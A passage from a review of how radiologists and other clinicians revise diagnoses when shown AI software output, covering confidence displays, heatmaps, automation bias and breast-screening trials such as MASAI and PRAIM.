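The size of the software's error had a clearer effect. When the software was within 20 points of the experts' average, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points. Such large errors were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with more than 176,000 readings in the most accurate group.

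Overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size, and some underestimates helped. The largest underestimates were associated with a loss of 3.6 points, though the uncertainty range included a gain. The lesser harm from underestimates seems to conflict with the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which experienced readers overlooked cancers that the software had missed. But an underestimate here could mean a score of 20% when the experts' average was 45%, which is very different from missing a definite cancer.

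The results on experience also seem to conflict with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose very experienced readers were better at resisting wrong BI-RADS categories. Both could be right, because Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the net effect. A reader who gives the software little weight is misled less when it is wrong but also helped less when it is right.

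### Confidence and the decision to revise

Readers are more willing to revise when they are unsure. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents each read mammograms of 223 breasts, for a total of 2,230 readings. These were diagnostic examinations, and about half of the patients had no symptoms. For each breast, the residents chose a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with their own first answers and the software's output, which was "no findings" or a low, medium or high level of suspicion.

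The residents changed the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. They changed at least one of the two in 24.3%.

| Initial confidence | Changed category, confidence or both |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 76.7% |
| 2 | 62.9% |
| 3 | 49.6% |
| 4 | 17.9% |
| 5 (highest) | 5.3% |

The residents changed the category in 23.3% of readings at confidence 1, 27.0% at confidence 2 and 3.6% at confidence 5. Good weighting would produce broadly this pattern, because the same evidence is less likely to change a decision when the reader already has strong grounds for it. But the pattern is only sensible if confident answers are more often right. In the chest X-ray experiment, the software harmed some confident radiologists, so their confidence did not protect them from bad revisions.

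The direction of the changes usually matched the software's output. When the software reported high suspicion, the residents raised the category 63 times and lowered it three times. When the software reported no findings, they lowered the category 67 times and raised it 12 times.

Of the 216 changes of category, 131 (60.6%) brought the resident closer to the category chosen by two expert radiologists, and 80 (37.0%) took the resident further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents improved more at identifying the breasts that the experts had put in category 4 or 5, which usually leads to a biopsy. They identified 82.3% of these with the software and 72.0% without it, with no corresponding rise in false alarms.

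Confidence rose much more than exact agreement did. The share of readings rated 4 or 5 for confidence increased from 70.0% to 81.3%. In 325 readings, the residents changed only their confidence, and in 83.4% of these they said this was because they trusted the software more than their first judgement. Because there was no second reading without software, some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the images again.

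### Right and wrong reliance

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, classified each decision by whether the person agreed with the software and whether the software was right. Their participants were 51 high-school students with no medical training, so the resulting rates do not apply to clinicians. The experiment is mainly useful for showing how much such rates depend on who decides the right answer.

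The students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays in two sessions 28 days apart, one with software and one without. In the session with software, they first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then saw the software's answer, its confidence and a heatmap, and made a final decision. The researchers had chosen the images so that the software was right on 70% of them, according to the labels in a public database.

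A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents regraded the same 50 images. They placed 23 in an uncertain grade between healthy and diseased and gave a clear answer for the other 27.

| Final decision | Database labels, 50 images | Panel, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct output | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Disagreed with correct output | 19.1% | 11.4% |
| Agreed with wrong output | 15.6% | 7.8% |
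| Disagreed with wrong output | 14.4% | 14.5% |

The students ended up agreeing with 73% of the correct outputs and 52% of the wrong ones when the database labels determined which outputs were correct. Using the panel's grades instead changes these figures to 85% and 35%, which suggests much better judgement. Part of the difference is due to the panel's figures excluding the most ambiguous images.

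Some of this agreement existed before the students saw the output, so their revisions show the output's influence more directly. The students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones, according to the database labels. They made 61 good changes and 40 bad ones according to the panel's grades.

Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from images on which the panel could not give a clear answer. The software was trained on the same database's labels, so it could lead students to label doubtful images as the database does without making them better at recognising disease. The panel's standard is also open to dispute, because its members often disagreed before they discussed the images. Studies that rely on expert opinion share this weakness, although Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they left out cases on which their experts were not clearly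 decided.

The confidence score shown to the students was also easy to misread. It was the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, as in the larynx study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues. A 60% probability of disease therefore appeared as "disease" with 20% confidence. The researchers did not test how the students understood the number.

### Trainees and experts who disagree with the software

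*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that experience affects how clinicians revise their diagnoses. The developers of ReVision, a retinal AI model, asked 33 ophthalmologists to diagnose 154 retinal photographs covering 21 conditions. The ophthalmologists recorded a diagnosis and their confidence, then saw the software's five most likely diseases, five likely lesions and heatmaps, and gave a final answer.

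When their first diagnosis disagreed with the software's top suggestion, trainees changed it in 75.4% of cases and experts in 42.6%. Experts have good reason to change less often if their first answers are more accurate, but they may have changed their diagnoses too rarely. Trainees' accuracy rose from 51.5% to 75.5%, and all the experience groups finished between about 72% and 76%. Experts who combined their greater knowledge effectively with the software's suggestions should have finished ahead of the trainees.

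Overall accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. Of the revisions, 70.4% corrected an error, 6.3% replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, and 23.3% replaced one wrong diagnosis with another or otherwise failed to reach the right one. Of the diagnoses that readers kept, 19.5% were errors the software's suggestions could have corrected.

These percentages have different bases, so comparing them requires converting each to a share of all readings. The share of revisions that were good was 64.1 percentage points higher than the share that were harmful, and accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points, so readers must have revised about 23% of their diagnoses. Harmful revisions therefore made up about 1.5% of all readings, while errors that readers kept despite a helpful suggestion made up about 15%.

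This ratio depends on the task. The readers were often wrong at first and the software was often right, so the readers had many chances to reject good advice and few to accept bad advice. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong, following bad advice was a much larger problem.

### How the same reader can underuse and overuse a score

The retinal results also allow a rough comparison of how the same readers responded to good and bad advice. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the software offered a helpful suggestion, they ended up with the right diagnosis about half the time. When their first diagnosis was right and the software was wrong, they gave up the right diagnosis about a third of the time. These estimates assume that the readers changed their diagnoses in response to the software. They suggest that the readers could tell good advice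 from bad to some extent, but sometimes rejected good advice and accepted bad advice.

Automation neglect means that readers give scores too little weight on average. Experiments on automation bias usually count how often readers follow wrong advice. A reader can give every score too little weight and still follow some wrong ones, because even a small change in the reader's estimate can push a doubtful case over the threshold for action.

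In the earlier breast screening example, a top score had a likelihood ratio of about 9, and the programme recalled women whose chance of cancer was at least 10%. Suppose a reader gives the score a weight of 0.26, as in the chest X-ray experiment, and their own judgement full weight.

| Reader's first estimate | Estimate with correct weighting | Reader's actual final estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
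| 2% | 15% | 3.5% | No recall |
| 8% | 44% | 13% | Recall |

If the first woman has cancer, the reader has missed it by neglecting good advice. If the second woman is healthy, the score has led the reader to recall her unnecessarily, and experimenters would probably count this as automation bias. Yet the reader gave the score the same low weight both times. The second recall was also reasonable on the evidence available, because giving the score its correct weight would have made the case for recall even stronger.

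The second table row assumes that the score adds independent evidence. If the score mostly repeats what the reader has already noticed, even a small increase from 8% would be too much. Readers can therefore overreact in particular cases while underusing the software on average.

Telling readers to trust the software more would therefore lead them to accept more good advice but also to follow more wrong scores, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse. To improve on both counts, readers would need to recognise when a score adds something they have not already taken into account.

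### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that most cases should go either to the software alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. The software alone did better than radiologists using it when it was confident that a finding was absent, but when it was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Radiologists also took about 4% longer to read cases when they saw its output.

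They calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the software when looking for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the software's output is free. If missing a finding costs less than $100, the software should decide almost every case. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the software's probability. If radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who could see that probability.

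Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician-scientist Eric Topol. He describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a press release about the editorial from RSNA (2025). One of their models gives some cases to the software, others to radiologists, and the rest to both together, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

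The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues considers one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show several. The software might be confident about one and uncertain about another, so a radiologist may still have to read the image. A radiologist who knows that only uncertain cases arrive without a score can also infer that the software did not find the image clearly normal, and may read it differently from the radiologists in the experiment. The comparison also treats the experts' opinion as the truth, so it cannot measure how much disease the software would catch or miss on X-rays that the experts misread.

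## Experiments that compare displays

Agarwal and colleagues would withhold the software's scores from readers in most cases. If readers misuse a score, a less drastic response is to change how the software displays it. The same output can appear as a word, a number, a graph or a coloured overlay, with or without a stated confidence level.

A fair test of displays must use the same images and the same underlying output for each version. If readers do better with a heatmap and a percentage than with no software, the improvement may come entirely from the software's answer. Measuring what the heatmap or the percentage added requires a comparison with the answer alone, which few experiments include.

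### Words, graphs and overlays

*Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format* (2025) reports an experiment in which five experienced radiologists and three residents read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. They read the X-rays without AI and with AI output in four forms: one word (normal, mild, moderate or severe), a graph of probabilities, a heatmap, and the heatmap and graph together. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

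Before seeing any output, the readers were usually right about whether a patient had COVID, and they rarely changed their minds afterwards. About 1% of decisions changed for the better and fewer than 1% for the worse, which is too few to rank the four forms by accuracy. The more complex forms tended to increase reading time and made readers look back and forth more often between the X-ray and the output.

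These results are about whether disease is present, and one word may be enough to convey that. A graph is more useful when the reader has to choose between neighbouring grades. Ophthalmologists had to do this in the experiment by Sayres and colleagues, and a histogram of the software's scores improved grading.

*Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task. Ten radiologists, two of them trainees, looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. Tissue samples had confirmed the nodules on 81 of these, and CT scans had confirmed that the other 59 were normal. The radiologists read the X-rays either without software output or with one of three displays, in sessions four weeks apart.

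| Output shown | Readers' AUC | P value against no software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | |
| Text only | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Only the simplest display clearly improved the radiologists' performance. Eight of the ten preferred the most detailed display, even though the radiologists did no better with it than without software.

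The table doesn't prove that the confidence score did harm. The fall from 0.82 to 0.77 is as large as the rise from 0.82 to 0.87, but its P value is far higher, so the score's effect probably varied much more between readers or images. Anyone deciding whether to add a score to a text display needs to know whether the gap between 0.87 and 0.77 could be due to chance, but the planned comparisons were with no software, so the published P values don't test that gap.

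The pattern may arise because text prompts readers to check the X-ray again for the nodule, while a low score beside the text gives them a reason to dismiss it. The experiment did not test this explanation.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of support for people diagnosing pigmented skin lesions: a probability for every possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and images of similar lesions. Tschandl and colleagues based the second on products already in use. According to HealthExec, 302 physicians from 41 countries took part, 169 of them board-certified dermatologists, and the least experienced benefited most from the software.

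Tschandl and colleagues found that showing physicians a probability for each diagnosis worked better than showing them similar images. With similar images, physicians have to judge how close the resemblance is and what it implies, whereas the probabilities already refer to the diagnoses they have to choose from.

A single malignancy probability can hide information the physician needs. In a hypothetical example, the network gives a lesion a 40% probability of melanoma, 10% of basal cell carcinoma (a much less dangerous skin cancer) and 50% of a harmless mole, so the malignancy probability is 50%. A lesion with 10% for melanoma and 40% for basal cell carcinoma would get the same figure, although a doctor would treat it with less urgency. Monika Janda, one of the researchers, told The Hippocratic Post that support has to be "simple, concrete, and in accordance with a given task". By that standard,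 one figure may suit a mammography reader who only has to decide whether to recall a patient, while a retinal grader choosing among five severity grades needs all five probabilities.

Even with a suitable display, wrong advice from faulty software misled physicians at every level of experience, including experts.

### Boxes, similar images and a random percentage

Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, doctoral students at Johns Hopkins University, led an experiment that varied the explanation, stated confidence and correctness of diagnostic advice. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes the design. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice that the researchers said came from an AI assistant as accurate as experts in the field.

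For some participants, the assistant drew a box around the region it based its diagnosis on. Others saw a typical X-ray from an earlier patient with the same diagnosis. The advice was right on six of the eight X-rays. Each diagnosis came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%.

| | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
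| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but each participant saw only two wrong answers from the AI, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also spent less time considering advice that came with a box, and agreed with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, said that relying too much on the computer is a problem "because AI is not always right".

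Weighting the two rows by how often the advice was right gives an overall accuracy of about 76% with boxes and 71% with a typical X-ray. Accepting all the advice without looking at the X-rays would have given 75%. Participants therefore did roughly as well with boxes as they would have by accepting all the advice, which is an improvement only because the advice was usually right. No group saw the diagnosis without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

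The confidence figure did not significantly affect how useful participants found the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnosis. Its effect on accuracy differed between radiologists and other physicians. When the advice was right, the other physicians were more accurate with boxes than with a typical X-ray only if the stated confidence was at least 80%, while radiologists were more accurate with boxes only if it was below 80%.

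The experiment does not isolate the effect of the percentage. When the assistant's stated confidence was high, the researchers also drew more precise boxes and chose more typical X-rays for comparison, to make the assistant realistic. Participants may have responded to those differences instead of the number, so the experiment does not establish that software should show different explanations to specialists and to other doctors.

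The researchers also chose the percentages at random, so a wrong diagnosis was as likely as a right one to be shown with 90%, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the figure. The experiment can therefore show how doctors react to a percentage beside an explanation, but not how much an informative percentage would help them.

### A percentage after a heatmap

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, ran an online experiment with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, using confidence percentages from a real network that was often wrong. Each participant judged X-rays from three of 21 examinations of the arm and hand, seeing each image first without a heatmap and then with one. After viewing all the images in an examination, they saw the network's verdict on whether it showed an abnormality, with a percentage for the network's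 certainty.

| | Accuracy alone | After the heatmap | After the verdict and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right (12 examinations) | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Software wrong (9 examinations) | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Only the gain when the software was right was statistically significant, and part of that gain may have come from seeing more images rather than from the software. Participants judged one image at a time in the first two columns but a whole examination of two or more images in the last, and an abnormality that is hard to see from one angle may be obvious from another. Rainey and colleagues also asked for a judgement of the whole examination just before the verdict appeared, which would have been the right comparison, but left those answers out of the analysis. Seeing more images cannot easily explain why accuracy fell when the software was wrong, so the wrong verdicts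 probably did some harm.

The heatmap alone did not help the radiographers. On examinations that showed an abnormality, their accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap and rose to 72% after they saw the verdict. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, readers followed wrong advice about half as often when they also had a heatmap. Those readers knew which category the heatmap was meant to support, whereas the radiographers saw the heatmap before the software's verdict. They had to guess whether a coloured area meant a fracture or only the part of a normal bone that the network had used.

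Students were more easily swayed than qualified radiographers, and said they had changed their minds after 32.7% of the verdicts, compared with 19.3%. When the software was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points from start to finish, compared with 4.3 for the radiographers. Trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups, which was reasonable because the software was wrong on nine of 21 examinations.

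Every verdict came with a percentage, so the results don't show how participants would have responded to the verdict alone. The conditions were also far from clinical. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone, and their unaided accuracy was close to chance.

The experiment is more useful for showing how a confidence score can fail. The network had done well on test images from the collection used to train it, but poorly on these images from an Australian hospital. It gave the wrong verdict on one examination with an abnormality with 99.3% confidence, and the right verdict on another with 83.6%. Two examples do not measure calibration, but they show that a high score does not guarantee a correct verdict on images unlike those used in training, where a reader most needs a warning.

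### A well-calibrated label that brought no gain

Readers might benefit if the stated confidence were accurate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this outside medicine in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

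Half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the researchers set the adviser's accuracy to match exactly. In every 100 missions, the adviser was right in 45 of the 50 labelled "highly confident" and 30 of the 50 labelled "somewhat confident".

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
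|---|---|---|
| Students who saw no label | 88% | 73% |
| Students who saw a label | 89% | 72% |
| – when it was "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| – when it was "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The labels did not improve overall accuracy, although the students clearly used them. They agreed more readily and decided faster when the adviser's confidence was high, which helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong. They were about equally able to tell right advice from wrong under both labels.

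The labels could help only a little in this task, because students who saw them were already close to the best they could do by following confident advice and otherwise relying on their own judgement. Based on the figures in the table, they chose correctly on about 44 of the 50 highly confident missions, and accepting every recommendation would have given them 45. On the other 50, they were right about 41 times, or 82%, the same as their average in practice missions without the adviser. Labels might help a reader more if they cannot check the software's answer as directly as these students could.

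The researchers also varied how much of its reasoning the adviser displayed. When it showed more, students accepted 91% of correct recommendations instead of 86%, but they rejected wrong ones about as often. The boxes on chest X-rays similarly made people more willing to accept advice but no better at spotting errors.

Earlier results reviewed by Tatasciore and colleagues are mixed. Pilots deciding how to deal with ice on an aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they could see the system's current confidence, but many did the opposite of any low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. In another experiment, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. They did no better when the software gave its certainty as a percentage or as a likelihood ratio, such as 39 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the right quantity for combining evidence, but showing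 it to people was evidently not enough to make them use it well.

### Telling readers when not to rely on the software

A display can also include advice on how to use the software's answer. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues presented such a display for mammography at RSNA's conference in December 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how the display places each case in one of three zones. The software's positive answer is reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative answer is reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

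| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading without software | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With a standard AI score | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The differences in specificity, positive predictive value and AUC were not statistically significant. Hall gives the sensitivity with the three zones as 95% in the article's text but 93% in its summary.

A gain of more than 20 percentage points over a standard score would be remarkable for a change only in the reliability information shown to readers. But readers can also find more cancers by recalling more women. The lack of a significant difference in specificity does not rule this out, because a small study can miss a large difference.

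The study appears to have been small. The three sensitivities correspond to 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, and 60 would be the total if three readers each read 20 cancers under each condition. This is only a guess, since larger numbers could give the same percentages, but Bahl herself said that the result needs larger reader studies.

The predictive values also show that the test set was unlike a screening population. Around half of the cases must have been cancers, because readers with a sensitivity of 61.7% had a negative predictive value of only 66.4%. If exactly half were cancers, specificity would have been about 76% without software, 66% with the standard score and 88% with the three zones. Differences that large would matter a great deal to women without cancer, but in this study they could not be distinguished from chance.

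In a programme with 60 cancers among 10,000 women, the negative predictive value would be about 99.7% even for the unaided readers, because nearly everyone they cleared would be healthy. It could rise by at most 0.3 percentage points. The increase from 66.4% to 94.6% is therefore a poor guide to how much more a woman could trust a negative result in real screening.

The AUC is another reason for caution. If readers really detected another third of all cancers with no loss of specificity, the AUC should have risen too. Either the study was too small to confirm the rise, or readers became more willing to recall without getting much better at ranking mammograms by suspicion. A conference result like this can justify a larger experiment that fixes the boundaries of the zones on one set of images and tests them on another. It does not yet show that the three zones reduce automation bias, which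 would require counting separately what readers did when the software was wrong.

### Preparing the reader

Teaching clinicians about the software's strengths and weaknesses in advance might help them interpret its output. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested two tutorials with 20 radiologists from seven Dutch medical centres. Both tutorials used three CT scans to demonstrate an obvious cancer, a false alarm and a missed nodule. In one, the radiologists also answered four questions about the software and received feedback on their answers.

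Each radiologist then assessed lung nodules on seven more scans, first alone and then with the software's output. All of them saw the nodules the software had detected, its classification of each as benign or malignant, and its confidence score. Half also saw an explanation listing each nodule's size, density, edges and location.

Both tutorials improved the radiologists' understanding of the software, but neither the version with questions nor the explanations made a significant difference to how often they later changed an assessment. Across all groups, radiologists changed their nodule count in 27 of 140 assessments, the estimated chance of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. Most changes were towards more nodules, a higher chance of cancer and earlier follow-up.

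Those changes would probably look good on these scans, because all seven came from patients with lung cancer. In a screening programme, where most nodules are benign, the same tendency could lead to many unnecessary scans. The experiment also had only five radiologists in each combination of tutorial and display, so it could have missed all but large differences between the groups. Ewals and colleagues had planned for a difference such as 30% of recommendations used in one group and 10% in another.

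The explanations had an unintended effect on trust in the software, which fell significantly among radiologists who saw them. The network could not produce explanations, so two experts had written them, though the participants did not know this. The features listed were therefore not necessarily connected to the network's estimate. A radiologist who saw a small, smooth nodule marked as malignant had good reason to become suspicious, so lower trust may have been the correct response.

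After seeing the output, the radiologists changed their confidence in their reported nodules in 82 of 140 assessments, usually upwards, but they changed the number of nodules in only 27. The residents in the mammography experiment by Cîrlig and colleagues also gained confidence more often than they changed their assessments.

### Does it help to show confidence?

Dratsch and colleagues suggested showing the probability of each output to protect against automation bias, and Bahl criticises standard mammography software for giving a score without showing how reliable it is. Showing this information is a reasonable idea, but the direct evidence that it helps is weak. Tang and colleagues found no benefit from text with a confidence score, and accurate labels did not help the students choosing vehicles. The most encouraging result came from the three-zone display, which replaced a number with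 an instruction.

Part of the difficulty is that the experiments define "confidence" differently. In the Dutch experiment, it was the share of answers of the same kind that were right, which depended heavily on the software's classification. A benign classification with low confidence was right 94% of the time, while a malignant classification with high confidence was right only 38% of the time. The display showed these percentages, but a radiologist who looked only at the small bar graph for "high" confidence could easily have mistaken a nodule that was more likely benign for a probable cancer. In the larynx and knee experiments, confidence was the gap between the two most likely answers.

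Even a clear and accurate score helps only if it changes what the reader should do. In an invented example, software is right on 95% of the 80 images it labels "confident" and 70% of the 20 it labels "uncertain". A reader working alone is right on 85% of the first group and 60% of the second. If the reader must choose between the two answers with no other information, the software's answer is the better choice in both groups, so the label should not change the reader's choice. A reader who ignored the software whenever the label was "uncertain" would get 12 of those 20 images right instead of 14.

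If the same reader were right on 85% of the uncertain images, following the label would give 17 correct answers there instead of 14. The value of the label therefore depends on whether readers are good at the cases that are difficult for the software. The pathologists in the larynx experiment were not, so telling them to rely on their own judgement would have meant using it where it was weakest. A second pathologist or another test might have been more useful.

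With a fixed rule, readers do not have to interpret the software's confidence. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands applied one to more than 40,000 past screening mammograms, with the software deciding some cases and radiologists the rest. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), this would have reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection. AJMC reports that the software had a higher AUC on the examinations it classed as certain than on the uncertain ones, so its confidence was informative. But because the study used past readings, it could not show whether radiologists would read differently if they received only the remaining cases.

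## Trials and large evaluations in breast screening

To learn how readers behave when their decisions affect a woman's care, researchers have to use the software in a working screening programme and wait to see which women have cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, MASAI was the first randomised trial to do this for mammography.

### How MASAI used the score

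The trial randomly assigned women screened in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022 to an AI arm or a control arm, in which two radiologists read each examination without AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI arm and 52,872 in the control arm.

In the AI arm, Transpara gave every examination a score from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings, a feature Lund University describes as support for detection. The readers decided whom to recall, but recall was the default for the highest scores. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*, written early in the trial, reports that the plan was to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk except for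 obvious false positives.

The sorting rule accounts for nearly all of the reduction in readings. If a tenth of examinations score 10, then 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports an actual reduction of 44%.

The rule is safe only if most cancers score 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* checked this on Norwegian mammograms with version 1.7, which MASAI used. That version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers. If the Swedish figures were similar, only one reader examined about one in eight screen-detectable cancers, and that reader saw a score below 10.

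### Interval cancers and sensitivity

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, including cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. This rate is harder to improve than the number of cancers detected, because a programme can raise detection by finding tumours that would never have caused trouble. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in The Lancet in January 2026.

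| | AI arm (95% interval) | Control arm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the control arm, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Under the protocol, AI support was non-inferior if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the control arm's. The interval's upper limit is just inside that margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

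MASAI did not show a reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the P value was 0.41. Some accounts of the trial nevertheless present the 12% difference as an established effect. ecancer reports that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, whereas the expert position paper gives the same figure but notes that it was not significant. If the true rates were exactly those in the table, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each arm to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference, compared with about 53,000 in each arm of MASAI.

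The interval cancers in the AI arm also looked somewhat less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control arm; 38 were stage T2 or above (generally more than 2 centimetres across), compared with 48; and 43 were subtypes other than luminal A, the least aggressive subtype, compared with 59. The researchers report these counts descriptively, and chance could produce differences of this size.

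The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (P = 0.031), but most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 of 420 cancers in the AI arm and 262 of 355 in the control arm. If the AI arm had had 93 interval cancers, as the control arm did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

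Random assignment should have given the two arms about the same number of women with cancer, yet the AI arm has about 65 more diagnoses. Chance may explain some of them. The rest are probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screen, or never. Earlier diagnosis can help a woman if her tumour would have grown, but otherwise treatment can only harm her. The position paper argues that finding the extra cancers was a benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which are still confined to the duct or lobule where they began. The next screening round would be a better test, because the AI arm should have fewer cancers in that round if the software only made diagnoses earlier.

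This extra detection came with few additional false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised by Sánchez, readers recalled 2.2% of women in the AI arm and 2.0% in the control arm, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

Other programmes may not get the same results. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial used one software system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with radiologists of moderate to high experience. The machine type matters particularly for a rule with a fixed cut-off, because the Swiss and Swedish comparisons found that the right threshold depends on the manufacturer. The software has also changed. In the Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5%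 of screen-detected cancers, so the same rule would now send more of them to two readers.

### Was it the marks or the sorting?

MASAI changed the number of readers, what they saw on the screen and what they were supposed to do with the highest scores at the same time. Its result therefore applies to the combination of changes and can't show whether displaying scores and marks improved the radiologists' reading. Separating the effects would take at least one more trial arm, for example one that sorted examinations by score but hid the score and the marks from the radiologists.

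Some indirect evidence suggests that the sorting alone was not responsible. In the Victorian simulation, the pathway closest to MASAI's found fewer cancers than ordinary double reading when it assumed the software had no influence on readers. If the same was true in Sweden, the readers in MASAI must have used the software's output to more than make up the loss. But the Victorian simulation used different software and arbitration rules, so this evidence is only suggestive.

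Even without marks, the score might have changed how radiologists read. If 10% of the examinations in the AI arm scored 10 and the Norwegian shares applied, about one in 18 examinations that scored 10 contained a cancer that screening detected, compared with about one in 1,100 of the rest. A radiologist who sees a score of 10 has good reason to search the examination more thoroughly and to recall on weaker evidence, much as the readers in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did when cancer was common.

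Two other studies each changed only part of what MASAI changed. In ScreenTrustCAD, also Swedish, the radiologists did not see the software's results, so the software acted as an independent reader. One radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. A Korean study of 24,543 women compared radiologists' readings with and without the software's assistance. According to *Artificial intelligence–driven multimodal fusion for precision diagnosis and personalized management*, assistance raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, about 17 more cancers, without a significant change in recalls. This was a relative rise of 14%, compared with 29% in MASAI. The Korean result makes it plausible that seeing the output helps readers in routine screening, but the three studies used different programmes and reading rules, so subtracting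 one percentage from another would not isolate the effect of seeing it.

### An alert after the reader has decided

In PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, the software showed its warnings only after readers had formed an opinion, whereas readers in MASAI could see a score beforehand. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe PRAIM in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

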